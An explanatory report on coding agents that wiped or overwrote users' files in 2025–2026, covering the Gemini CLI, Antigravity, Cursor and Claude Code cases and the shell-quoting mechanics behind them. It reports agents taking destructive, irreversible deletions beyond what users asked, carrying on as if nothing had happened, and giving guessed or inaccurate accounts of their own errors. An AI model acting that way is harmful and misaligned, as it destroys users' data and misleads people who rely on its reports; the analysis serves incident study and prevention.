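# File-system wipes by command-line and IDE coding agents in 2025

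## How a coding agent comes to run commands on a user's files

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model plans a software task and carries it out by calling tools, including ones that run commands on the user's computer. Some, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, run in a terminal, the text window where people type commands. Others, such as Cursor and Google's Antigravity, are part of an integrated development environment (IDE), the editor in which programmers write and test code. During 2025, users of all four products reported that an agent had destroyed files they had not told it to destroy. The losses ranged from a single folder of work to a whole drive or a home directory, the folder that holds a user's own documents and settings.

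*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using coding agents in the millions and collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a common nickname for auto-run, a setting that lets agents run commands without the user's approval.) Not all users program for a living. The man whose drive Antigravity wiped was a photographer and graphic designer who knew a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript (The Register, *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025). Another user, rediron78, who lost a home directory while using Cursor, was moving from systems management into programming and credited Cursor with projects they could not otherwise have done (*Critical Safety Incident*).

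### From a request to a deleted folder

A session begins when the user opens the agent in a project directory and types a request. Suppose that the project sits in `D:\gallery` on a Windows computer, and that the request is "clear the project cache". A cache holds temporary files that a program can rebuild, so deleting it should cost nothing but a little time. The request then takes the following route:

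1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the request to the model along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model generates a tool call: structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For this request the tool is likely to be the shell tool, which runs any command string, and the string might be `rmdir /s /q "D:\gallery\image cache"`.
3. The harness applies its permission rules, asks the user for approval if the settings require it, and passes the string to a shell.
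4. The shell, a program that interprets command lines, splits the string into a command and its arguments and executes it. Windows has two common shells, cmd.exe and PowerShell. Unix systems such as macOS and Linux mostly use bash or zsh.
5. The operating system checks that the user's account may delete the folder, and deletes it.
6. The harness collects any text that the command printed and returns it to the model, which generates another tool call or a closing message to the user.

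This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the task is finished or the user stops it. Zhong and colleagues note that one session can last hundreds of rounds.

The user's four-word request goes through several translations before it becomes a deletion, and an error in any of them can change the target. The model does the first translation by supplying a path based on the text of the session so far, because the user never typed one. If it supplies the wrong folder, every later step can work correctly and still delete the wrong thing.

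The tool call is then encoded, commonly in JSON, a data format in which a backslash or quotation mark inside a piece of text needs an extra backslash in front of it. The command above becomes `rmdir /s /q \"D:\\gallery\\image cache\"`, and the harness removes the extra backslashes before it starts the shell. Windows separates the parts of a path with backslashes, so there are more chances for error on Windows than on a Mac.

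The shell then applies rules of its own. Quotation marks keep a name that contains a space in one piece; without them, cmd.exe would read `D:\gallery\image cache` as two folders, `D:\gallery\image` and `cache`. Shells also replace some symbols with actual paths before the command runs, which is called expansion. In bash and zsh, `~` becomes the home directory and `*` becomes a list of the names in the current folder. A relative path, one that does not start from the root (the top directory of a drive or file system), is resolved from the working directory, the folder the shell is currently in. The command `rmdir /s /q cache` can therefore delete a different folder if the working directory changes.

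On Windows, a command sometimes passes through two shells. In PowerShell, `rmdir` is an alias for the deletion command `Remove-Item`, which does not accept `/s` and `/q`. An agent working in PowerShell may therefore use `cmd /c` to run the older `rmdir` in cmd.exe. Both shells then parse the same text, but they have different rules for quotation marks and backslashes.

Deletion commands normally print nothing when they succeed, so the model receives the same blank result whether it has emptied a cache or a drive. Unless a later command happens to reveal that files are missing, the model gets no sign that anything went wrong. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one of them, its message right after erasing a file was "No problems occurred". The 68% figure also covers overwritten files and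 leaked credentials.

### The user's own privileges

A coding agent can wipe a user's files without special privileges. Operating systems grant permissions mainly to accounts, and an agent on a local machine normally runs under the account of the person who started it. Its commands can therefore change whatever that person could change by hand, including files outside the project such as family photographs, saved passwords and the contents of a second internal drive. Opening the agent in a project directory sets the starting point for relative paths but does not by itself confine commands to that directory.

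Operating system files usually have stronger protection, because changing them requires administrator rights. This is of limited help to the computer's owner. A commenter in the forum thread *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* noted that anyone can download those files again, while the personal files in the home directory may exist nowhere else. macOS also shields some locations even from programs the user has started. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user reported that these protections blocked some of the deletions, but personal files outside the project were still lost.

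### Built-in tools and the shell tool

Most harnesses let the model access the file system through built-in tools and a shell tool. Each built-in tool does a fixed job, such as reading a file, editing it or searching a folder. The harness contains the code for that job and receives the path as a separate input, so it can check whether the path is inside the project before running the code. With the shell tool, the harness receives a string that could contain any command and passes it to another program to run. The path rules for built-in tools do not apply to shell commands.

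Coding agents usually delete directories through the shell tool because they lack a dedicated tool for it. Zhong and colleagues list the built-in file tools of six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code Copilot. Only Cursor's list includes a dedicated tool for deleting files, and none includes one for deleting directories. Agents also need the shell to run compilers, test suites and package managers. Harnesses can filter shell commands by their text or run them in a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files a command can reach, but both measures have gaps.

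### What rm and rmdir do

When a person deletes a folder in the Windows File Explorer or the macOS Finder, the system normally moves it to the Recycle Bin or the Trash, where the person can restore it. Command-line tools such as `rm` on Unix, `rmdir` in cmd.exe and `Remove-Item` in PowerShell skip this step and remove files and folders directly from the file system. A developer replying in the Cursor forum thread *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* recommended treating such deletions as non-recoverable by definition, since the Recycle Bin has nothing to restore. Recovery software can sometimes retrieve the data if nothing has overwritten it yet.

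Without options, `rmdir` removes a directory only if it is empty. With `/s`, it deletes the directory and everything beneath it, but cmd.exe first asks the user to confirm. Adding `/q` only suppresses that question. With or without `/q`, the deleted files do not go to the Recycle Bin.

The Unix command `rm` works similarly. By default it deletes files but not directories, and `-r` makes it delete directories and their contents. `-f` suppresses the error message for a path that does not exist and the confirmation prompts, which appear mainly for write-protected files. Even without `-f`, `rm` deletes most files without asking. It also accepts any number of paths on one line, so a single stray path at the end of a sensible list can cause a serious loss.

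An agent has a practical reason to use the quiet forms, because a command that asks for confirmation can hang when nobody is there to answer. But the quiet forms also remove a person's last chance to notice a wrong path, and auto-run removes the harness's own approval prompt too.

### What counts as a wipe

In the 2025 cases, a file-system wipe means that a coding agent running on a person's own computer destroys that person's files without being asked to, and no attacker is involved. The agent usually deletes the files, but overwriting them has the same effect. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent was asked only to move some files, and the reported loss came from move commands that wrote one file over another.

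The definition excludes leaked passwords and keys, as well as attacks in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or project file. It also excludes damage to remote systems, such as the production database that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted in July 2025. Like Zhong and colleagues, it excludes deletions that the user asked for.

Of the paper's 290 reports, which run from February 2024 to March 2026, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a path for an attack, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated impact. Among the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks, deletion accounts for 39% of the operations, behind overwriting and other harmful writes at 44%. Harm to a user's own files outside the project appears in 14%. These figures don't show how often wipes happen per session or per user, because the reports come from people who chose to post them,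 205 of them as GitHub issues, and nobody has a matching count of the sessions that went well.

### The main reported cases

The evidence for the dates of the best-known cases varies in quality. rediron78 dated the loss to 27 May 2025. *Cursor tried to wipe my computer* (2025) includes version details that describe a build of 15 June as six days old, which puts the report at about 21 June. Similar details in *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor* show a build of 21 October 2025, so the report is from that date or later.

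The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the Gemini CLI incident to 21 July, and the same organisation's product page, *Antigravity IDE*, dates the Antigravity one to 27 November. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series by Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, dates the Reddit post about Claude Code to 8 December. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the command on his blog a day later. The command comes from an explanation Claude generated after going through the user's log, not from the log itself.

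Other reports give less detail. In *Evil Claude Cursor*, a Linux user with a build from 25 June 2025 said `rm` had deleted a home folder but did not give the full command. *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* named neither the command nor the operating system.

| Date (2025) | Tool | System | Reported command | Reported loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Cursor | Ubuntu Linux | `rm -rf ~/` | Home directory, including about six hours of recent work | rediron78 |
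| About 21 June | Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | macOS | `rm -rf /crushwork ~/` | Desktop files and keychain; full extent unknown | *Cursor tried to wipe my computer* |
| 21 July | Gemini CLI | Windows | A failed `mkdir`, then a series of move commands | All but one of the files moved | AI Incident Database |
| 21 October or later | Cursor | Windows | Four commands, the last of them `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"f:\work\...\""` | Entire F: drive | *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor* |
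| 27 November | Antigravity | Windows | `rmdir /s /q d:\` | Entire D: drive, most of it backed up elsewhere | AI Incident Database; The Register |
| 8 December (date of post) | Claude Code | macOS | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | Most of the user's files, through the home directory | Willison; Docker |

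## Moving files into a folder that was never created: Gemini CLI, July 2025

In the Gemini CLI case, Anuraag Gupta asked the agent to move some files and could not find them afterwards. The agent had not run a deletion command. Gupta published an explanation that each moved file had overwritten the one before it, but this does not match how Windows moves files, and he later found the files in the root of his C: drive. Successive moves can still destroy files in the way he described, as they did in 2026 on a Cursor user's Mac, where only one of about 883 images was left.

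### The request and the commands

Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. A Slashdot summary of a Mashable article quoted him describing himself as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", which means building software by prompting a model instead of writing the code. He opened Gemini CLI in `claude-code-experiments`, a folder he had set up for his tests. In one request, he asked the agent to rename the current folder "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files in it to "anuraag_xyz project".

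According to AI Incident Database, Gupta attached a log of the session to issue 4586 on Gemini CLI's GitHub page. Programmers also discussed his write-up in a Hacker News thread, which the site frontpage has copied. Their quotations and Slashdot's summary give this sequence:

1. The agent failed to rename the folder, because it was running inside it, and announced "a different approach".
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. In a path, `..` means the parent folder, so the new folder should have appeared next to `claude-code-experiments` on the desktop. The command printed no error.
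3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The files left the original folder, but the subfolders stayed, because `*` in this command covers only files.
4. It moved the subfolders individually.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and did not find it. The agent searched several times and did not find it either.

The agent wrote in its final message, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It blamed a `mkdir` command that had "likely failed silently" and moves that had sent the files to "an unknown location". No output had shown `mkdir` failing, so this explanation was a guess, as agents' explanations of their own errors often are.

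In the same message, the agent also said that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project directory. But it had just used shell commands to move files out of the project, and it could have used another to search the rest of the drive for them.

### Gupta's explanation

In the write-up, Gupta started from the agent's premise that the new folder never existed. The Windows `move` command puts a file into the destination folder under its old name if that folder exists. If nothing exists at the destination, `move` treats the last part of the path as the file's new name. Gupta reasoned that each file matched by `*` had therefore been renamed `anuraag_xyz project`, replacing the one before it.

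Suppose that a folder contains `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and that the destination `..\archive` does not exist. Gupta's explanation would produce the following steps:

1. `a.txt` moves to the parent folder and becomes a file named `archive`, with no extension.
2. `b.txt` moves to the same place under the same name and replaces it. The contents of `a.txt` are gone.
3. `c.txt` replaces that file in turn. The contents of `b.txt` are gone too.

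The original folder is now empty, and the only file left is `archive`, which holds the contents of `c.txt`. A folder of any size would lose all but one of its files, which is the loss the AI Incident Database recorded.

The `move` command both moves and renames files, partly for historical reasons. In the thread on frontpage, commenter int_19h noted that Microsoft's DOS had a separate rename command, `ren`, from version 1.0. Microsoft added `move` only in DOS 6 and let it rename files as well. Another commenter, crazygringo, argued that a safe design would use separate commands for moving and renaming, and refuse to overwrite anything by default.

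Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command-line tool worked and that AI had helped him analyse and write that part of his account. He invited experts to check it.

### What Windows does with the same command

Several commenters in the frontpage copy took up the invitation. Gupta had cited Microsoft's page on `move` for his explanation, but gerdesj and magicalist read the page and did not find the behaviour he described. Two others, layer8 and Ukv, reported that when the wildcard covers several files and the destination does not exist, `move` rejects the whole command with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file." Another commenter, llm_nerd, said that `move` creates the missing folder instead. The exact error text supports layer8 and Ukv's account, but in neither account would the files overwrite one another.

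Files would be overwritten only if they were moved one at a time, and even then `move` prompts for confirmation when a person types the command. In a test that fireattack posted, moving a file onto an existing one produced the prompt "Overwrite D:\3\test\1? (Yes/No/All):". According to layer8, `move` skips this prompt inside a batch file (a saved script of commands) unless the command includes `/-Y`, so an agent that ran its commands this way without `/-Y` would not get the prompt. `move` would still not combine several files into one.

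PowerShell behaves differently, so it matters which shell ran the command. AI Incident Database quotes a description of Gupta's log as the "full powershell conversation", but that probably refers to the terminal in which he started Gemini CLI. According to a September 2025 copy of Gemini CLI's documentation page *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, the agent's commands ran through `cmd.exe /c` on Windows and `bash -c` on other systems. The copy is slightly later than Gupta's session, but the session fits its description, since `move *` left the subfolders behind, whereas the PowerShell equivalent, `Move-Item *`, moves folders as well as files.

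`Move-Item` can also rename a file instead of moving it when the destination is missing, but it does not replace an existing file unless the command includes `-Force`. Gupta's explanation therefore fails in PowerShell too, because in the three-file example `a.txt` would become `archive`, and PowerShell would report an error for each of the other two files and leave them where they were.

The session contained more evidence against overwriting. Ukv pointed out that `mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails, and here it had printed none. Gupta suggested in the write-up that the many error codes `mkdir` can return might have confused the agent. Another commenter, gwynforthewyn, replied that programs seldom need to tell these codes apart, because they check whether the command's exit status, a number it returns when it finishes, is 0, which means success.

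A chain of overwrites would also have left a file named `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop. According to clippyplz, the session's output showed no such file. If nothing by that name existed when the subfolders were later moved, the first one should have been renamed `anuraag_xyz project`, and Gupta would have found it on the desktop.

### Where the files went

In the last comment in the frontpage copy, suttontom linked to the GitHub issue and quoted a later post by Gupta: "Okay, my bad. I did find these files in the C:\ root". Gupta apologised for the alarm and wrote that the agent's responses and later analyses by Gemini and Claude had misled him. He still considered the behaviour a bug, though "not nearly as severe".

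The quotation is second-hand, but its explanation fits the session better than overwriting does. `mkdir` printed no error, the moves appeared to work, and nothing turned up on the desktop, as would happen if the files had gone to another folder. The files in the 21 July case were therefore probably misplaced, and the loss of "all but one" file probably never happened. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) presented the deletion as permanent, and AI Incident Database still does despite the correction.

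In the thread, Ukv guessed that `mkdir` had succeeded but `..` had pointed to an unexpected place, perhaps because the harness ran the command from its own installation folder. That would not put the files in the root of the drive, though a quoting fault could.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, repaired a fault of this kind in another Windows program (*Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"*, 2026). Like Gemini CLI, that program used the JavaScript runtime Node.js. When Node.js passes text to another program on Windows, it puts a backslash before any quotation mark in the text. cmd.exe does not recognise `\"` as an escaped quotation mark, so the backslash can end up in the path.

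In Gupta's session, the model's command `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would then have reached cmd.exe as `mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`. The path now starts with a backslash, which on Windows means the root of the current drive. The `..` has no effect there, because the root has no parent. `mkdir` would have created `C:\anuraag_xyz project` without an error, and the `move` commands, which used the same path, would have put the files there.

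This is an inference, because a session log records the command the model generated, and the fault would arise afterwards, when the harness starts cmd.exe. If it is right, checking for the new folder before the move might not have helped, since a check with the same quoted path would have found the folder in `C:\` and passed. Listing the parent folder with `dir ..`, which needs no quotation marks, would have shown that the new folder was missing from the desktop.

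Gupta was lucky that the command only moved his files, leaving them intact in the wrong place. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user described a similar quoting fault in a recursive deletion.

### Unix mv and the 883 images

The Unix command `mv` also moves and renames files, and it has a similar safeguard. QNX's *mv (host)*, a reference page for an `mv` that follows the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, lists two forms of the command. One takes a single source and its new path. The other takes any number of sources and a directory that must already exist.

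The same command line can therefore work or fail depending on how many files a wildcard matches. In a terminal session that zeitounator (2023) posted, `mv` renamed a program file with a version number in its name to `app.jar` when only one file matched. When two files matched, `mv` stopped with an error because `app.jar` was not a directory. In the frontpage copy, do_not_redeem tried to move three files into a missing folder on Linux and also got an error. Gupta's command would not have overwritten anything on Linux either.

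This safeguard applies only when one command has several sources. A loop that runs `mv` once per file gives it one source and one target each time, which is a valid rename. If the target already exists, `mv` normally replaces it without a confirmation prompt. The table shows what would happen to the three example files if `archive` did not exist.

| Shell | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe | `move * ..\archive` | Error; all three files stay in place |
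| cmd.exe | Three single moves | Prompt before each overwrite, or silent overwriting in a batch file |
| PowerShell | `Move-Item * ..\archive` | `a.txt` becomes `archive`; errors for the other two, which stay in place |
| bash or zsh | `mv * ../archive` | Error; all three files stay in place |
| bash or zsh | Three single moves | Only the contents of `c.txt` survive |

*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a 2026 Cursor forum report, describes the outcome in the last row. A macOS user asked the agent to rename hundreds of images in one folder and leave the other files alone. About 883 images had names of the form `ToBeNamed_*.jpg`. The new names were supposed to keep each image's bag number and sequence number, with endings such as `_0001.jpg`.

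The agent wrote a loop that compared each old name with a pattern, captured the numbers, and inserted them into the new name. Bash stores captured text in the variable `BASH_REMATCH`. The Mac's shell was zsh, which uses a different name unless the user changes a setting. `BASH_REMATCH` was therefore unset, and zsh normally replaces an unset variable with nothing. Names that should have been `New_0001.jpg` and `New_0002.jpg`, for example, would both have become `New_.jpg`.

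Each image given the shared name replaced the one before it, leaving only one file of about 50 KB. About 250 other files in the folder were unharmed. The user found no local snapshots to restore from, and reported that the agent had not checked for duplicate names beforehand or counted the files afterwards.

The evidence for this loss is stronger than in Gupta's case, although the report does not include the loop. The two shells do differ in this way, and the fault would leave a single file, as reported. A Cursor staff member who replied accepted that the files had been lost to overwriting and mentioned the `BASH_REMATCH` difference as an easy mistake. The loop was apparently correct for the shell it was written for. Gemini CLI runs commands with `bash -c`, so the loop would probably have renamed all the images correctly there, on the same Mac.

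### Commands that stop instead of overwriting

A slash at the end of the destination marks it as a folder, so a missing folder causes an error instead of a rename. According to the frontpage copy, fireattack tried `move 1 ..\1\` in cmd.exe, which printed "The system cannot find the path specified." and moved nothing. Another commenter, ac29, described the same protection on Linux. On Windows, if the path is in quotation marks, some programs read the trailing backslash and the closing mark together as a literal quotation mark.

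Another option is to make the move depend on the folder's creation. In cmd.exe, bash and zsh, `&&` runs the second command only if the first reports success, so `mkdir ..\archive && move * ..\archive\` would stop after a failed `mkdir`. PowerShell 5.1, the older version that comes with Windows, does not support `&&`.

`mv` also has options for the case where two files would get the same name:

- `mv -n` never replaces an existing file. In the image case, the first rename would have gone ahead and the other 882 images would have kept their old names. The option works on both Linux and macOS, but it can skip files without a message, so the user still has to check the result.
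- `mv -t archive a.txt` names the destination folder first and never treats it as a new file name. If `archive` does not exist, the command fails even with a single source. The GNU version of `mv`, which most Linux systems use, has this option, but the one that comes with macOS does not.
- `mv --backup=numbered`, also a GNU option, keeps every replaced file under a numbered name. Plain `--backup` usually keeps only the latest replaced version, so a long chain of overwrites would still destroy most of the files.
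- `mv -i` asks before it overwrites. This helps a person at the keyboard more than an agent. Some systems, such as Tiny Core Linux, turn it on through an alias, but bash normally ignores aliases when it runs a command through `bash -c`.

As fireattack objected, nobody can be sure a model will include the trailing slash, and the same is true of these options. For bulk renames, the Cursor staff member who replied to *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* recommended a dry run, in which the loop prints each command with `echo mv "$src" "$dst"` instead of running it. Instead of reading all 883 lines, a user could extract the new names and pass them through `sort | uniq -d`, which prints only duplicates. Any output means files would overwrite each other.

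The dry run has to use the same shell as the real one, because in bash the faulty loop would have printed 883 different names. Adding `set -u` at the start is simpler. It makes both shells treat an unset variable as an error, so in zsh the loop would have stopped before renaming the first image.

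## A cache cleanup that emptied a whole drive: Google Antigravity, November 2025

Gupta's files survived because Gemini CLI had only moved them. Four months later, another Google agent, Antigravity, ran a deletion command on the wrong path and emptied the D: drive of a photographer in Greece. He had copies of most of the files on another drive, but recovery software did not restore his lost photos and videos.

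In an interview with The Register, the photographer gave his name only as Tassos M. because he did not want a permanent online link to what could "become a controversy or conspiracy against Google". He had already described the loss on Reddit, under the name Deep-Hyena492, and uploaded an 11-minute video. Nearly everything published about the case comes from the post, the video and the interview.

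### The request and the empty drive

Tassos was using Antigravity to build a program for photographers who have to pick a few good shots from a large set. The program would let him rate each image and then sort the images into folders by rating. Google had launched Antigravity on 18 November 2025, nine days before the reported date of the wipe.

Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* and How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025) give this sequence:

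1. While troubleshooting the app, Tassos needed to restart its server, the program that runs a web app during development.
2. The server's cache had to go first, so he asked the agent to delete it. How-To Geek gives `.vite`, a cache folder of the development tool Vite, as the kind of folder the agent should have deleted.
3. The agent ran an `rmdir` command.
4. Tassos found that his D: drive was empty.

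He asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete everything on the drive. "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that," it replied, and apologised at length. The conversation could continue because Antigravity normally installs on the C: drive, which the command had not affected.

The agent suggested that he stop using the drive, try recovery software or hire a professional. Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure* reports that he tried the recovery program Recuva, but it could not recover any images, videos or other media. Techlomedia's *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* instead reports that Recuva returned files but none of them opened. It adds that the agent had already tried to restore the project by itself and had probably overwritten some of the deleted data.

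Tassos had a backup of most of his work, according to The Register and PiunikaWeb (2025), though several reports left the impression that he had lost everything. He therefore permanently lost the smaller part of the drive's contents, and neither outlet describes what it included.

### What Turbo mode allowed

Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* describes three options for terminal commands:

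- **Off:** the agent asks before every command, except those on a list the user has allowed.
- **Auto:** the agent decides whether to run a command or ask first.
- **Turbo:** the agent runs every command without asking, except those on a list the user has denied.

New users chose among these during installation. A Coding Blocks walkthrough of the setup screen shows four presets, with "Agent-assisted development" marked as recommended. Under that preset, the agent runs most commands automatically and asks for approval when it judges this necessary. Turbo let the agent run more commands without approval, so Tassos was using a riskier setting than the one Google recommended.

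A deny-list entry for `rmdir` might have stopped the command, but to add one, Tassos would have needed to know that `rmdir` existed and that the agent was likely to use it.

Another setting, off by default, lets the agent view and edit files outside the current project. According to How-To Geek, Tassos commented that Antigravity never asked him for access to the whole drive. If he had left the setting off, it did not protect him, probably because the agent ran `rmdir` through the shell tool.

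### The command and the agent's account of it

Most retellings give the full command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. How-To Geek printed it without saying exactly where it came from, which could be the video or a screenshot. The AI Incident Database has the same command, but this is not independent confirmation, because its entry draws only on the How-To Geek article and one from The Register that does not include the command.

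The agent's messages are a different kind of evidence because it wrote them after the deletion, in answer to an upset user's questions. In the first message quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it was looking at logs from an earlier step and that its `rmdir` command "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive". In the second, it wrote that the command appeared to have been "critically mishandled by the system". The first message leaves open whether the model supplied a wrong path. In the second, the agent attributed the fault to whatever handled the command after the model generated it. Both messages contain the word "appears", and neither includes a log line.

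They do support the narrower conclusion that an `rmdir` command ran with the `/q` option and reached the root of the D: drive. This matches the empty drive that Tassos found.

The second message also contained an error that spread widely: "Because the command used the /q (quiet) flag, it bypassed the Recycle Bin". `rmdir` skips the Recycle Bin with or without `/q`, which only suppresses the confirmation prompt. How-To Geek repeated the agent's claim as fact. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* went further, stating that the flag meant "no file recovery".

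The mistake matters because a reader could conclude that banning `/q` would make an agent's deletions reversible. Without `/q`, the command might have stopped at the confirmation prompt and left the files in place, but if the agent had answered "yes", the command would have deleted them just as permanently.

### Why the command reached the root

The most common explanation is a fault in the quotation marks around the path, which can turn a longer path into the root of a drive. Techlomedia attributes this explanation to the chat logs, so the source is again the agent's own account. Other Windows users have reported the same kind of fault with Cursor.

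A quoting fault is hard to reconcile with the reported command, though. If the model generated `rmdir /s /q d:\`, it supplied the wrong path itself, and no quoting fault is needed to explain the wipe. If a quoting fault cut a longer path down to the root, the model's tool call should contain the longer path, perhaps ending in `.vite`, and the reported command only describes the effect. The original tool call would show which happened, but the published accounts do not reproduce it.

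A simpler version of the theory is that a space in a folder name caused the wipe. In the discussion thread *computer, please do something*, a commenter who had watched the video traced this idea to one of Tassos's comments and noted that it was only his guess. A space alone would not normally have this result. Without quotation marks, cmd.exe would split `d:\photo app\.vite` into `d:\photo` and `app\.vite`, neither of which is the root. The split would produce `d:\` only if the space came directly after the first backslash.

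The same commenter complained that troubleshooting was impossible because Antigravity hid the model's reasoning and the output of its commands. Others in the thread and under the Tom's Hardware article suspected that Tassos had invented the story. The video makes that less likely, but no outside party has published an examination of his computer or session log.

Another suggestion is that the agent marked its own command as safe. Antigravity's shell tool has an input called `SafeToAutoRun`, which the model sets to true or false for each command. *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026), a user's bug report from 28 February, describes this input. The user searched two of the application's main code files, did not find the input's name in either, and concluded that Antigravity ignored it. But the search did not find the shell tool's name in the agent's code either, so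 another component may handle commands and may also read the input.

The input probably made no difference for Tassos, because Turbo runs every command that the user has not denied, however the model rates its safety. It could matter in Auto mode, where the agent decides when to ask, but a model that is mistaken about which path it is deleting may well rate the deletion as harmless. The input would not explain how the path became `d:\` in either mode.

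### The dispute over responsibility

Many replies on Reddit blamed Tassos for turning on Turbo. He accepted part of the blame but argued that "the responsibility is shared" between a user who trusts such a tool and a company that builds it with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". PiunikaWeb quotes a blunter answer that if there was any chance of such a mistake, "the only option should be OFF".

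Other commenters said he should have kept backups or run the agent in a container, an isolated environment with access only to selected files. Tassos replied that he was a casual developer and that the setup process had never suggested such precautions, according to Windows Central. Google advertised Antigravity to professionals and to hobbyists "vibe-coding in their spare time", and described it as "built for user trust". How-To Geek thought he should not have given the agent so much control, but found it hard to fault him given that advertising.

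The critics have a point about the Turbo setting, since the setup screen offered more cautious options and Google documented that Turbo would run commands without asking. In *computer, please do something*, one commenter objected to the name because people may take "Turbo" to mean only that the agent works faster.

The choice of Turbo explains why Tassos did not see the command before it ran, but not why the path was wrong. Switching to Auto would not have guaranteed a prompt either, because in that mode the agent that generated the command also decides whether to ask. A commenter quoted by How-To Geek could reproduce the problem only in Turbo. In another test, described in *computer, please do something*, an agent with tighter permissions declined the deletion because its "instructions" did not allow it. The commenter who described the test wanted the software to block the command instead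 of leaving the decision to the model.

Tassos's argument about guardrails is strongest here. Clearing a cache never requires deleting the root of a drive, and hardly any other programming task does. Google could have made Antigravity refuse to delete a drive's root, or at least ask first, without making Turbo much less convenient.

He told other users to avoid Turbo, at least at first. In the video he also said he loved Google and used all its products, but didn't think he would use Antigravity again.

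### Google's response

A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company took such issues seriously and was "actively investigating what this developer encountered". Google does not appear to have published the result. The AI Incident Database entry, created on 28 March 2026, four months after the wipe, records only that Google was investigating.

Google did change Antigravity's permissions during 2026, although it has not publicly linked the changes to this case:

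- It added a sandbox for terminal commands, at first only on macOS and switched off by default, as DeepakNess, in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, reported. DeepakNess welcomed the feature, then turned it off because the agent kept asking him to run the same command to fix file permissions.
- By June, Windows had a "Sandboxed" mode too. A user with a build from 17 June wanted to keep it on, but reported in *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode* that commands hung.
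- Version 2.1.1, released on 22 June, added checks on sensitive folders. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph, in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, the agent must ask before it accesses folders such as `.cache`, but only if the user has enabled strict mode.
- On 12 October, Google put a permissions picker in the message box, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

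Google's advice to new users also became more cautious. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* tells them to choose "Review-driven development", the preset in which the user approves terminal commands. Agentpedia, a third-party guide, reports that Google's documentation now labels the option to run commands automatically "high autonomy, high risk".

The original sandbox worked only on Macs, so it would not have helped Tassos, who used Windows. The later Windows sandbox might have helped if he had chosen it over full access.

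### Reports from 2026

Antigravity users continued to report lost drives in 2026, but with weaker evidence. In *Antigravity Delete My C: Drive*, David_Alves described two wipes about two months apart, on two computers. Before the second, he had asked the agent to close any processes using a project folder so that he could delete it. He said he lost the recovery phrases for his cryptocurrency in the first wipe and two months of work in the second. His post includes no command or log. A Google representative apologised and said the company had escalated the issue, and two other users replied that they had also lost files.

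A more detailed report, *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), concerns a Windows 11 laptop on 21 July 2026. The user had told the agent to delete the session's working folders and start again. In the message the user posted, the agent said it had run `rmdir /s /q \`, which here would have targeted the root of C:. The command is plausible, but it comes from an agent's account after the event, as do the explanations Tassos received.

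In the thread's first post, the user reported irreversibly losing decades of files and said the agent had acted without asking for confirmation. Later in the thread, however, the user wrote that most of the files had been recovered from cloud copies, that Antigravity frequently asked for permission, and that people naturally keep clicking "approve" after hours of smooth operation. It is therefore unclear whether the command ran automatically or the user approved it.

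## How a quoted Windows path becomes the root of the drive

The command in the July 2026 Antigravity report, `rmdir /s /q \`, targets the root of the shell's current drive. A Cursor user's records from June 2026 show how an agent can run such a command even though the model wrote the full path of the right folder. The model quoted the path, and two Windows shells with different quoting rules then read it.

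### The Cursor case of June 2026

On 15 June 2026, the user asked Cursor's agent to move the current workspace folder from the desktop to the D: drive. Auto-run was on. The move succeeded, and the agent then decided by itself to delete the empty folder left on the desktop. According to *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, it described this step as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". With the folder's path shortened, the command was:

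`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\folder\"" 2>&1; python -c "..."`

The part before the semicolon starts cmd.exe and tells it to delete the folder. `2>&1` adds any error messages to the normal output. The Python command then checks whether the folder still exists.

The deletion went through the whole C: drive. The user estimated the loss at about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows. Cursor's data folders survived, and the user copied them before reinstalling. They included Cursor's conversation database, which contained the text of the command and about 95 KB of output. Nobody has published a comparable record for Tassos's D: drive.

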